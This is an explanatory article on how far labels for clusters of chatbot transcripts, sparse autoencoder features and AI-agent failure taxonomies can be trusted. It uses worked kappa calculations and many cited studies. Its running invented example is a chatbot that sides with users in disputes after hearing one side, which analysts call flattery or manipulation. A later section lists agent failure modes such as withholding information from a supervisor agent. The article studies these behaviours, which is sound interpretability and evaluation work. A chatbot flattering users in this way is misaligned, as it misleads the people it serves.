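# How Reliable Are Labels for Machine-Discovered Clusters of Model Behavior?

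## What does a label for a machine-discovered cluster claim?

Researchers who study AI systems often have more data than anyone can read, such as millions of chatbot conversations or records of the activity inside a language model (a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word). Unsupervised methods sort this data into groups without predefined categories. Some gather similar conversations into clusters. Others split a model's internal activity into many thousands of features, which are units that are active on some texts and inactive on the rest.

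Machine-discovered clusters and features have numbers but no names. A labeler looks at part of cluster 17 or feature 4,202 and writes a label for it, which is a short name or description such as "requests for medical advice" or "legal terms". People used to write these labels, but now another language model usually does. Most readers then see only the label. They count the conversations under it, compare its frequency between two models, or adjust a model because of it.

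Readers usually take several separate claims from a label of three or four words, even though it looks like a plain description. Evidence for one of these claims can leave the others unsupported.

### From transcripts to a named cluster

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (Soroka, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical way of clustering conversations. A language model first summarizes what the user wanted in each conversation. An embedding model then turns each summary into a vector, here a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The k-means algorithm groups the vectors. Finally, a language model receives ten random summaries from inside a group and ten from outside it, and writes a description that should fit the first ten but not the second ten.

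In k-means clustering, the analyst picks a number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centers among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This tends to reduce the total squared distance between vectors and their centers. The algorithm produces k groups whether or not the material contains k kinds of thing. Conversations may form a continuous spread with no natural gaps, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio*, their account of Anthropic's tool for studying chatbot use. Soroka and colleagues deliberately start with too many groups and then have a language model decide which to merge.

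In an invented archive of 2,000 conversations with a general-purpose chatbot, one tenant writes that the boiler has been out for nine days, that the landlord ignores every text, and that they need help with an email. The chatbot replies that nine days without heating is unacceptable and that the tenant is completely in the right, then supplies an email demanding a repair by Friday. The summarizing model, asked only what the user wanted, writes "The user wants to write an email demanding that a landlord repair a boiler." The embedding model turns only that sentence into a vector. K-means groups the vector with 29 others, whose summaries concern a gym that keeps charging a former member, an airline that will not refund a canceled flight, a neighbor who drums at midnight, a colleague who took credit for someone else's work, and similar grievances.

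A language model receives ten of the thirty summaries, plus ten from elsewhere in the archive, and names the cluster "Drafting complaint messages". An analyst then opens the full transcripts and notices that in nearly all of them, the chatbot assured the user that they were right after hearing only one side. None of the summaries mention this. The analyst names the same cluster "Siding with the user in a dispute".

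Both names are defensible, since each fits nearly everything in the group. But one describes a writing task and the other a possible fault in the chatbot, and they come apart as soon as new conversations arrive:

| New conversation | "Drafting complaint messages" | "Siding with the user in a dispute" |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot drafts a complaint to a bank, after pointing out that the contract allows the fee | Fits | Does not fit |
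| A user describes a quarrel with a sister and asks who is right; the chatbot picks the user | Does not fit | Fits |
| The chatbot drafts a complaint to a hotel and assures the user that they deserve a refund | Fits | Fits |

Real collections have the same ambiguity. Soroka and colleagues ran their method several times on each of several datasets and got highly stable clusters on all but two. One contained conversations with an assistant for insurance underwriters, which a reader could sort by underwriting task or by the type of business seeking insurance. The other contained programming conversations, which a reader could sort by kind of question or by programming language.

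A label also depends on the namer's instructions and on whether the namer has access to the other clusters. The prompt that Soroka and colleagues used introduces the group as task descriptions that "all have something in common" and asks for one sentence about it. A model that finds nothing in common has no obvious way to report that. In the simplest pipeline that Dar (2026) describes in *Taxi*, a system for sorting the steps of AI agents' work, the language model names each cluster without access to the others.

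### From internal activity to a named feature

The route to a named feature starts inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, or activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A single position in that list, a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a combination of a few active units out of many thousands. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, gave an early demonstration on language models. If x is the list of activations, the first half of the network computes

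f = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a table of learned weights with one row per feature, b holds one learned offset per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting number for each feature is its activity. The second half of the network rebuilds x by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each scaled by that feature's activity. Training minimizes the error of the rebuilt version plus a penalty on the total activity. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token.

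*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains such networks on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, using JumpReLU in place of ReLU. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. For the smallest model, the paper uses dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, with a target average of 80 or 160 active at a time.

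The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and sparse activity but doesn't refer to meaning, so a feature emerges as a row of weights without a name. The name has to come from activating examples, the texts on which the feature is active. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) recorded feature activity over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave an explainer, the language model that writes the label, 40 snippets of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked. One feature was active in snippets such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position". A scorer, also a language model, then uses the description to predict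 where the feature is active. Labeling a million features this way costs about $200, which partly explains why so few people still write such labels by hand.

A study can also combine the two routes. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compressed a model's internal states during mathematical reasoning, ran k-means on the result, and had GPT-5.4 name each cluster from typical stretches of text. They formed the clusters on one part of the data, generated the names from a second, and tested them on a third. Splitting the data this way takes little effort and ensures that a name isn't tested on the examples used to write it.

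### The claims inside a name

A reader who sees "Drafting complaint messages" above a cluster, or "apostrophes" beside a feature, is likely to believe some or all of the following:

1. The members share the property.
2. Non-members lack it.
3. The property is why the algorithm put the members together.
4. If the group is a feature, the property describes what that unit does inside the model.

The claim that the members share a property is the easiest of these to check. The namer worked from ten of the thirty conversations, so the check has to use the other twenty, the held-out examples. If twenty is too many to read, the checker should read a random sample of them. Conversations near the center of the cluster are the most likely to resemble each other, so checking only those would make the name look more accurate than it is.

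Reading only a cluster's members cannot show that conversations outside it don't fit the label. Suppose that 28 of the 30 members fit "Drafting complaint messages" and that a search of the other 1,970 conversations finds 12 more that fit. The cluster then holds 28 of the archive's 40 complaint-drafting conversations, or 70%. Suppose also that 27 of the 30 members fit "Siding with the user in a dispute", but so do 300 conversations in other clusters, such as those about relationships, homework grades and office politics. That label fits 90% of the cluster, but the cluster holds only 27 of the 327 conversations that fit, about 8%. The label is still somewhat informative, because the behavior is about six times as common inside the cluster as outside it, but the cluster's size greatly understates how often the chatbot sides with users.

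For units inside a model, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) combines these two claims into one exact condition, that the neuron is active on an input if and only if the input belongs to the set the label picks out. The label "years between 2000 and 2003" fails if the neuron is inactive on "2001" or active on "pizza". *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) has a similarly strict definition of an interpretable feature, whose values must correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

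A label can accurately describe a cluster's members even when the cluster leaves out other cases that fit the label. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active almost entirely on apostrophes, so "apostrophes" accurately describes its members. But the feature did not activate on many other apostrophes, and different features activated on those in "we'll" and "don't". Someone who took the label to mean "this is where the model registers apostrophes" would miss those cases, and examining the feature's own activating examples would not reveal the mistake.

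*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a feature description as a hypothesis and grades the support for it. Support is weak if the label rests only on selected activating examples, and moderate if the label predicts activity on unseen examples, both positive and negative. Stronger support requires hard negatives (texts that nearly fit the label), counterexamples, and a demonstration that the description separates the feature from similar ones. The same standard applies to transcripts with little change. For example, a polite request to a landlord tests the label "Drafting complaint messages" better than a soup recipe does, because the request nearly fits the label.

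To test whether a property caused the algorithm to group the members, we can change that property, hold the rest fixed and run the grouping step again. If we rewrite the boiler conversation so that the chatbot stays neutral about the landlord but still drafts the email, the summary stays the same, because the summarizing model had to describe only what the user wanted. The vector and the cluster therefore stay the same too. So siding with the user cannot be what put the conversation in this cluster, even though the chatbot does it in 27 of the 30 members. It is more likely correlated with what the user wanted, since people who want a complaint drafted describe a dispute, and this chatbot tends to agree with people who describe disputes.

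The rival name should be tested the same way. A new summary could keep the broken boiler and the angry tenant but have the tenant ask for an explanation of housing law. If it lands in a cluster of legal questions, drafting was part of what held the original group together. If it stays in the original cluster, what the group shared may have been conflict, or just the vocabulary of conflict. Some clusters will have no clear unifying feature, because k-means had to draw a boundary somewhere or because a language model approved a merge. For features, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend controls that match the label's claim. A feature with a grammatical label should keep responding to the grammar when the words change, but a feature labeled as responding to particular words need not.

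### What a feature does inside the model

A label for a cluster of transcripts describes recorded conversations, and it can be good without any claim about the model's internals. A feature's label is easier to mistake for a claim about what causes the model's behavior, because "the refusal feature" sounds like the part of the model that makes it refuse.

Huang and colleagues separate what a unit encodes from what the model uses. A unit's activity can track a concept perfectly even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. To test for use, they swap values between two runs. For example, the model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. They record a neuron's value while the model processes the same sentence with 2023, then insert that value into the run with 2000. If the model relies on that neuron for the year, the answer should become 2024. They audited 300 labels that GPT-4 had written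 for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a small, old model, choosing among labels with high automatic scores. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test inputs that fit its label, and the label covered 50% of the inputs that activated the neuron. The swaps gave little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels suggested.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behavior, from its causal role, meaning the particular job it does. A successful intervention can establish the first without establishing the second. In one of their examples, suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The results differ because sudden silencing also disturbs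 circuits downstream. Similarly, when researchers remove some components of a language model, later ones partly compensate, so the measured effect reflects both the missing component's role and the response of the rest of the model.

The intervention can also create the effect that it seems to reveal. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which an edit changed a model's answer as the researchers had predicted, but through a pathway that the unedited model had never used. Another problem is that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the original activity imperfectly, so an experimenter who swaps in the rebuilt version with one feature altered has made two changes at once. Adding the rebuilding error back ensures that only the chosen feature differs. A feature that the model does use may also look useless when removed, if a second pathway carries the same information. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore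 recommend testing alternative pathways before treating a label as an account of the model's mechanism.

Some features are easier to understand by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one with no simple description in terms of its activating text, but raising its activity made the model produce words related to reputation. A label such as "leads to words about reputation" would be a claim about the feature's effects, and would need evidence of those effects, which a list of activating examples could not provide.

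### Reliability and validity

In the study of measurement, reliability is whether repeating a procedure, or changing who carries it out, gives the same result, and validity is whether the result is true of the thing it names. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that people who annotate text care about reliability because coders who sort the same items alike have probably understood the instructions in the same way, and will probably keep applying them consistently. They call reliability a prerequisite for showing validity, though it does not guarantee it. Artstein (2012) illustrates this in lecture slides with a thermometer that gives steady readings but is wrongly calibrated.

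Two careful people could agree on a wrong name for the invented cluster. Suppose both read the same ten summaries, which by chance all concern companies, and both write "Complaints to businesses". The name is wrong because the cluster also contains the drumming neighbor, the landlord and the thieving colleague. The raters made the same mistake because they saw the same partial evidence, and a third rater given those ten summaries would probably have made it too.

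Language models make this easier to overlook because they can be very consistent. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a Qwen3.5 model rated documents on three scales, such as how much concern for safety each one expressed, and repeated the exercise five times. Agreement between runs was 0.994 to 0.996, where 1 is perfect, but the paper concludes that this consistency was no evidence of validity. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports that most annotation teams nevertheless use agreement as their main measure of quality, partly because it is easy to calculate and the true answer is rarely available. They seldom check whether the same person gives the same answer on a different day.

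Treating agreement between analysts as a prerequisite for a valid label works best when every item has one right category. It needs more care when analysts have to invent the name. One analyst might name a cluster "Drafting complaint messages" and another "Siding with the user in a dispute", and both names can be true of nearly every member. Their disagreement doesn't show that either name is wrong, but it is evidence against treating either one as *the* description of the cluster.

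### Measuring agreement with kappa

Raw agreement can mislead even as a measure of reliability, because raters who mostly give the same answer will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose that two raters look at 100 clusters and judge whether each is coherent, meaning that its members have something recognizable in common:

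| | Rater B: coherent | Rater B: incoherent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: coherent | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| Rater A: incoherent | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of the 100 clusters, which sounds good. But A calls 87% of the clusters coherent and B calls 88% coherent. If each had handed out those verdicts at random, they would both have said "coherent" on 0.87 × 0.88 = 76.6% of clusters and both "incoherent" on 0.13 × 0.12 = 1.6%. Expected agreement is therefore about 78.1%, and

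kappa = (0.850 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31

As the table shows, kappa is so low because the raters agreed on only 5 of the 20 clusters that at least one of them called incoherent. They did not identify bad clusters consistently. If the verdicts had split about evenly between coherent and incoherent, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.70.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa is common in practice. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four sets of human annotations in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Raw agreement was above 85% in each, while Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was below 0.45. The rarity of positive labels partly explains the low alphas, so a low value doesn't prove that the raters were careless. In small samples, these values are also sensitive to single verdicts. If rater A changed one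 verdict in the example above, so that both raters called one of the 7 split clusters "incoherent", kappa would rise from 0.31 to 0.38. This sensitivity makes it worth publishing the whole table of counts.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends it to more than two, and Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows for missing judgments. Some versions of these statistics penalize small disagreements less than large ones. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), for instance, uses a weighted kappa that penalizes disagreements by the squared distance between two ratings.

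All of these measures compare judgments on a shared scale or list of categories, such as "coherent" and "incoherent". When people invent their own names for clusters, someone has to decide whether names like "Drafting complaint messages" and "Help with angry emails" count as the same answer before calculating agreement.

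## Do people who name the same cluster independently agree?

People who name a cluster from scratch rarely choose exactly the same words, though their names are often close in meaning. People usually agree more when they only rate a name that someone else gave it. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the task.

The studies below used clusters of forum posts, words, scientific papers or social media posts, except for one that looked at features inside a model. None used clusters of chatbot transcripts. Some of the differences between their results will come from the material, but in every study people looked at a sample from a group and judged what its members shared.

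### Naming a cluster from scratch

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) sorted 102,998 of these posts into 70 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). LDA finds words that tend to occur in the same posts. It describes each cluster as a list of words with probabilities, and each post as a mixture of clusters.

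Six of the researchers, who included philosophers and computer scientists, then named the clusters. For each one, a namer saw the ten most probable words and six posts, and wrote a name of one or two words or answered that no coherent name was possible. Every cluster got three independent answers. Two of the namers then compared the answers:

| Outcome | Clusters | Example of the three answers | Final name |
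|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | 17 | pets, pets, pets | pets |
| Similar meaning | 41 | celebration, gifts, celebrations | celebrations |
| Settled by deliberation | 9 | appearance, tattoos, appearance | appearance |
| No agreement, even after discussion | 3 | entertain, relationships, army | other |

The namers gave identical names to 17 of 70 clusters (24%), and identical or similar names to 58 (83%). The difference depends entirely on which names two people judged to be similar, and those two had supplied some of the names themselves.

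The nine clusters settled by deliberation are harder to interpret, because the paper describes them in two ways. In the main text, they are clusters that were given different names, which the two researchers then discussed. In the appendix, they are clusters where at least two answers matched, but the researchers chose a new name after a closer look. For one of these, all three namers had independently written "family", but most of the posts turned out to be about the death of a relative, so the researchers renamed the cluster "death". Under either description, the final names came from discussion, so they aren't evidence of independent agreement.

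Agreement on a name also didn't guarantee that the name distinguished one cluster from another. The researchers merged clusters with the same name, which reduced 67 named clusters to 47 topics. Five separate clusters had been named "family". Several people are likely to think of a broad, obvious name, but it may fit neighboring clusters just as well.

The namers also had a list of ten words for each cluster. One list began with "car, drive, ride, pick, gas, driver", which almost supplies the name. People who name clusters of AI transcripts may have no such list, for example when they name a k-means cluster from ten conversation summaries. In an earlier attempt, the same six researchers each read 20 individual posts without word lists and wrote whatever categories seemed to fit. Agreement was about 30%, partly because some of them used a few broad labels and others used many detailed ones.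 The two tasks differ in other ways, so the word lists may not explain all of the improvement.

### When do two names count as the same?

Counting only identical names as agreement understates how often people agree. "Celebration" and "celebrations" would count as a disagreement, even though nobody would act differently based on which one they read.

But the 41 clusters with "similar" names include larger differences. A post about a wedding guest list fits "celebrations" but not "gifts". For two other clusters, the researchers chose "race" over "racism" and "babies" over "pregnancy". "Race" names a subject, while "racism" implies that someone did something wrong, which matters in a study of moral judgment. So the namers' real agreement is probably between 24% and 83%, and the published counts don't allow a narrower estimate.

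An automatic comparison avoids relying on two people's sense of what is similar. Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, turn each name into a vector and calculate what they call label-shift. Suppose that two procedures have each named the same n clusters. If vᵢ and wᵢ are the vectors for the two names of cluster i, then

label-shift = [sim(v₁, w₁) + sim(v₂, w₂) + … + sim(vₙ, wₙ)] / n

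Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Despite its name, label-shift is higher when the names are more alike. It can give a high score to "black hole physics" and "physics of black holes", whereas an exact comparison would count them as a mismatch, just like "black hole physics" and "molecular biology".

Murray and colleagues used label-shift to compare names that language models wrote under different conditions. Names from GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o had an average similarity of about 0.95. When they gave the model only the titles of highly cited papers, without the cluster's key terms and journals, similarity to the original names fell to about 0.92.

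These numbers look high, but the researchers caution that label-shift is hard to interpret alone, and they compare it with the variation between repeated runs of one procedure. It would also help to know how similar the names of different clusters are. Labels for plant biology clusters share a lot of vocabulary, so even unrelated ones may have similar vectors. An average of 0.92 would mean much more if names for different clusters averaged 0.5 than if they averaged 0.9. Labels with opposite meanings can also have similar vectors, as "agrees with the user's complaint" and "disagrees with the user's complaint" might, because they share a subject and nearly all their words.

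A more direct test is to give people new conversations and ask, for each name separately, which ones fit. If people choose nearly the same conversations for "Drafting complaint messages" and "Help with angry emails", the difference in wording hardly matters. They would choose different ones for "Siding with the user in a dispute". This test takes more work than comparing words or vectors, but it replaces a vague question about similarity with yes-or-no judgments, for which researchers can calculate kappa.

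### Judging whether a cluster means anything

An analyst has to decide whether a cluster has anything to name before choosing a name. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) measured agreement on that decision in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. BERT is an early language model from Google that produces a vector for each word in its context. The researchers collected these vectors for about 210,000 words in news sentences and grouped them into 1,000 clusters using hierarchical clustering, which starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that fit together best.

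Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters. They saw each cluster's words, with more frequent words in larger type, and the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 clusters (87%) to be meaningful. The standard was generous, since a cluster could qualify through shared meaning, grammar or spelling, so even a set of hyphenated words was enough. Raw agreement on whether the clusters were meaningful was 92%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.61. Kappa was 0.64 when the annotators judged whether two neighboring clusters would form a meaningful group together.

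However, these figures compare each annotator with the final answer that the team settled on, not with the other annotators. That makes agreement look better, because each annotator's own judgment helped to determine the final answer. Suppose that the final answer was simply the majority's. Each annotator departed from it on about 8% of clusters, so roughly 25% of clusters had one dissenter. On those clusters, two of the three possible pairs of annotators disagreed. Any two annotators would then have disagreed on about 17% of all clusters and agreed on 83%. If each called 88% of clusters meaningful, they would have agreed on 79% by chance, and

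kappa = (0.83 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) ≈ 0.2

The real figure depends on how the team resolved its disagreements, but 0.61 probably overstates how well one annotator's verdict predicted another's.

Two people can agree that a cluster is meaningful for different reasons, so their agreement doesn't settle what to call it. One might notice that its words are German footballers' first names, and the other that they all begin a sentence. Dalvi and colleagues handle this sensibly by letting a cluster carry several labels, so that annotators don't have to choose between true descriptions.

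Their annotators also chose names from a growing list, to which the team added each label it settled on for use in the next round. This keeps wording consistent and saves time, but later annotators weren't naming independently. The published kappas measure agreement on the yes-or-no questions, not on the 174 resulting labels.

### Matching names to clusters

Researchers can avoid comparing wordings by asking people to choose a cluster's name from a list. Murray and colleagues showed annotators the titles of prominent papers and journals from a cluster and asked them to choose among four names. A language model had written one of the names for that cluster, and the other three came from randomly chosen clusters in the same field. Two annotators did this for 50 plant biology clusters and chose the same name for 38 of them (76%). Random choices would have matched about 25% of the time, so the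 chance-corrected agreement is about 0.68.

The researchers measured annotators' accuracy separately from their agreement with each other. Annotators chose the right name for 78% of plant biology clusters, 82% in both cancer research and psychology, and 90% in artificial intelligence.

The quiz has two weaknesses as a test of the names. The annotators saw the same papers and journals that the language model had seen when it wrote the names, not held-out examples. They could also sometimes find the answer by matching words. For example, one cluster included papers with "abscisic acid", a plant hormone, in their titles and was named "Plant Abscisic Acid Regulation and Dormancy Mechanisms", so someone who had never heard of the hormone could answer correctly.

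The result also depends on which wrong answers are offered. Nguyen and colleagues tested their finished topic names on 285 people recruited online, who read a post and selected every name that fitted it from a list of four. When the list held the four topics that LDA ranked most likely, 59% of answers included the top one. This rose to 68% when the researchers kept the same posts but replaced the third and fourth topics with random ones. Similarly, Murray and colleagues would probably have found lower accuracy if the wrong names had come from the most similar clusters, which readers are most likely to confuse.

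*Enriching Word Usage Graphs with Cluster Definitions* (Fedorova, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2024) reports much weaker agreement in a similar task. Each cluster contained sentences that use a word in one sense, and a computer-generated or dictionary definition served as its name. Annotators saw one definition and up to five sentences from each of two clusters, then answered whether the definition fitted the first cluster, the second, both or neither. For English definitions of Russian words, Krippendorff's alpha among three annotators was 0.314.

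Several things could explain why this is so much lower than in the plant biology quiz. Annotators who can answer "both" or "neither" have to decide how well a definition must fit, whereas in a forced choice they only need to pick the best option. The instructions required a definition to fit most of the sentences, which still leaves room for judgment. Working across two languages may have made that judgment harder, and the test covered only 39 clusters.

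The low alpha is easy to overlook because the combined result looks respectable. By majority vote, the annotators matched 72% of the definitions from the researchers' main method to the right cluster. They judged that another 15% fitted both clusters. But a majority vote counts a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous answer, so its accuracy can hide a lot of disagreement among the annotators.

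### Rating a name that is already there

Studies of machine-written names often ask people only whether a name is appropriate. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) clustered posts that moderators of the social network Bluesky had flagged, and had a language model name the clusters. Three annotators saw the name and ten sample posts for each of 31 clusters, and rated the name from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 4.58, and 92.5% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The annotators also agreed fairly well about which names were better (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.686).

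These results make it unlikely that many of the names were plainly wrong about the sampled posts. But asking people to approve a name is a weaker test than asking them to produce one. Suppose a cluster has five equally good names, and three people each pick one at random. All three will pick the same name only 4% of the time, but they will all approve any of the five if we show it to them. Both names for the invented complaint cluster would pass this test. A person who rates "Drafting complaint messages" looks for complaints, finds them, and has no reason to ask what else the conversations share.

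Rating one name for one cluster also doesn't test whether the name distinguishes that cluster from its neighbors. Singh and colleagues found clusters that the model named "Idiot accusations" and "Stupidity mockery" among posts that Bluesky had flagged as rude. A rater who saw ten posts from either cluster might well approve both names. Asking raters to match the names to the clusters would be a harder task, and would test whether they can tell the two apart.

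Producing a name has the opposite weakness: as with the two names for the complaint cluster, people can disagree and all be right.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows a rare comparison of two tasks done by the same people on the same material. The researchers used a language model to describe each sparse autoencoder feature in three parts: what text activates it, what words become more likely when an experimenter raises its activity, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature was active on text about tourism, and raising its activity made the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai more likely.

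Two researchers with experience of such features reviewed 40 of these descriptions, without seeing the automatic scores or each other's answers. They rated how plausible each proposed connection was on a five-point scale. They also sorted each feature into one of three categories:

- **Equivalent:** the activating text and the promoted words express the same concept, as when text about construction materials leads to "mortar" and "limestone".
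- **Shift:** the concepts differ but have a clear connection, as with tourism and Malibu.
- **Break:** the evidence establishes no connection, as when the word "progress" leads to British forms such as "whilst".

The researchers' plausibility ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.841. They agreed on which of the three categories applied for 28 of the 40 features, with a kappa of 0.576. The two kappas aren't directly comparable, since weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because ordinary kappa was still 0.826 when Liu and colleagues reduced the plausibility ratings to pass or fail.

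The two experts mostly agreed on whether an explanation was believable, but less often on what kind of connection it described. This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that about 71% of 215 well-described features are Shifts or Breaks. The researchers sorted those features with help from a language model, and the percentage could change considerably depending on where they drew the line between Equivalent and Shift. For example, construction materials and mortar could be seen as the same concept or as two related ones. The researchers also deliberately included low-, middle- and high-scoring explanations among the 40 features, which made it easier to agree on plausibility than if all the explanations had been fairly good.

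Language models can replace human raters, but they also sometimes disagree with each other. In Liu and colleagues' larger set of 250 features, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 80.4% of the proposed connections. The two human experts agreed on 92.5% of the 40 they judged, but the comparison is rough because the samples differed.

### The cost of more specific names

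Replacing specific names with broader ones can never reduce the raw rate of agreement, and it will often raise it. Two people who both write "stove use" also agree that the activity is cooking, and people who disagree about the stove may still agree on "cooking". Kappa is less predictable, because broader categories also make it easier to agree by chance.

Karpekov, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVER*, work on a problem where the choice of level is hard to avoid. Their system finds recurring patterns in data from motion sensors and similar devices in people's homes, and an analyst then names the patterns while watching a replay on a floor plan. Earlier systems used a fixed list of activities such as "Cooking" and "Relaxing". Karpekov and colleagues want finer descriptions, such as "Stove use" or the use of a particular armchair, because a change in someone's habits might be an early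 sign of cognitive decline. They report high agreement between raters about their clusters. The meaning of any such result depends on how specific the matching names have to be, as in this invented example:

| Pattern | Analyst A | Analyst B | Same activity? | Same detail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long activity beside the stove | Cooking: stove use | Cooking: stove use | Yes | Yes |
| Trips from kitchen to dining table | Cooking: setting the table | Cooking: serving food | Yes | No |
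| Two hours in an armchair | Relaxing: watching television | Relaxing: reading | Yes | No |
| Bedroom to bathroom at night | Hygiene: using the toilet | Sleeping: restless night | No | No |

The analysts agree on three patterns out of four when their answers are compared at the broad level, and on one out of four when the same answers are compared at the detailed level.

The armchair example shows that analysts who agree on a broad name may disagree about the details because the data can't settle them, not because the analysts made a mistake. A motion sensor can show that someone stayed in one place, but usually not whether they were reading, watching television or asleep. Karpekov and colleagues make the same point about existing datasets, where homes with few sensors don't provide enough information for finer distinctions.

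The same can happen with transcripts. Suppose three analysts read the complaint cluster, and one calls it "flattery", another "reassurance" and the third "deliberate manipulation". They might all accept a broader name such as "the chatbot supports the user's side", which describes something visible in the text. The more specific names add claims about the chatbot's purpose, which may not be possible to settle from the transcripts. Hierarchical labels, like those Dalvi and colleagues used, would let researchers report agreement separately for each level, so readers could see how much detail the analysts agreed on.

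## Do people agree when they apply behavior names to AI agents' records?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a code editor and reading the results. A run is the record of one attempt at a task. The runs studied in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) averaged more than 15,000 lines of text. To compare many runs, researchers label them with behavior names from a taxonomy, such as "step repetition", and count how often each name appears.

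People who use a taxonomy choose from the same set of names, so they disagree about whether a name fits rather than how to word it. Published kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance, range from 0.27 to 0.88. Much of that variation seems to reflect how fine the categories are and how long the annotators had already discussed them.

### Reading runs or clustering steps

People build some taxonomies by reading agents' runs, often using grounded theory, a method from sociology. They start without categories, write a short description of each thing they notice, compare new descriptions with earlier ones, and group those that recur. They stop when further reading turns up nothing new. The result is a list of names, each with a written definition of what belongs under it.

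Other taxonomies start from clusters. Dar's system, Taxi, applies k-means to the individual steps of runs. In the simplest version, a language model names each cluster from a few steps near its center. A new step joins the cluster with the nearest center, whatever that cluster is called. Once the clusters are finished, the same step always goes into the same cluster, so perfect agreement about membership would not be evidence that the name fits. A better test is whether people who read the step would choose its cluster's name.

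Dar also describes a more careful procedure, in which an AI agent treats each clustering as a proposal to examine. Before naming a cluster, it reads steps from the center, steps from the edge and a varied sample, along with the cluster's distinctive words. An incoherent cluster is easiest to recognize at its edge. For example, the central steps might all show an agent searching for a file, while those at the edge show it reading error messages that happen to contain file paths. The name "searching for files" would then fit the central steps but not those at the edge.

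The agent can then split this cluster or merge it with a near-duplicate. It names the clusters only after deciding which steps belong in each, since an earlier name might describe steps that have moved to another cluster. It also reads all the names together to check that they are clearly distinct and describe behavior at a similar level of detail.

Taxi can also turn clusters into defined categories. An analyst can use the clusters to identify behaviors, write a definition for each, and have a model choose among the definitions for each step, with "none of these" as an option. After that, a step belongs to a category if it fits the definition, as in a taxonomy built by reading.

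### How MAST reached a kappa of 0.88

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, names ways in which several agents working together can fail. Six experts developed it by reading 150 runs from five such systems working on programming and math problems. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results.

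For example, "step repetition" means unnecessarily repeating completed steps. "Information withholding" means failing to pass on something that another agent needs. In one run, an agent that handled a phone service didn't tell its supervisor the required username format, and the logins kept failing.

The kappa of 0.88 comes from a smaller exercise within the project. In each of three rounds, three experts independently labeled five new runs, then met to resolve their disagreements. Between rounds, they revised the taxonomy by rewording definitions and adding, merging or removing failure modes. They labeled 15 runs in total and spent about ten hours on the discussions alone.

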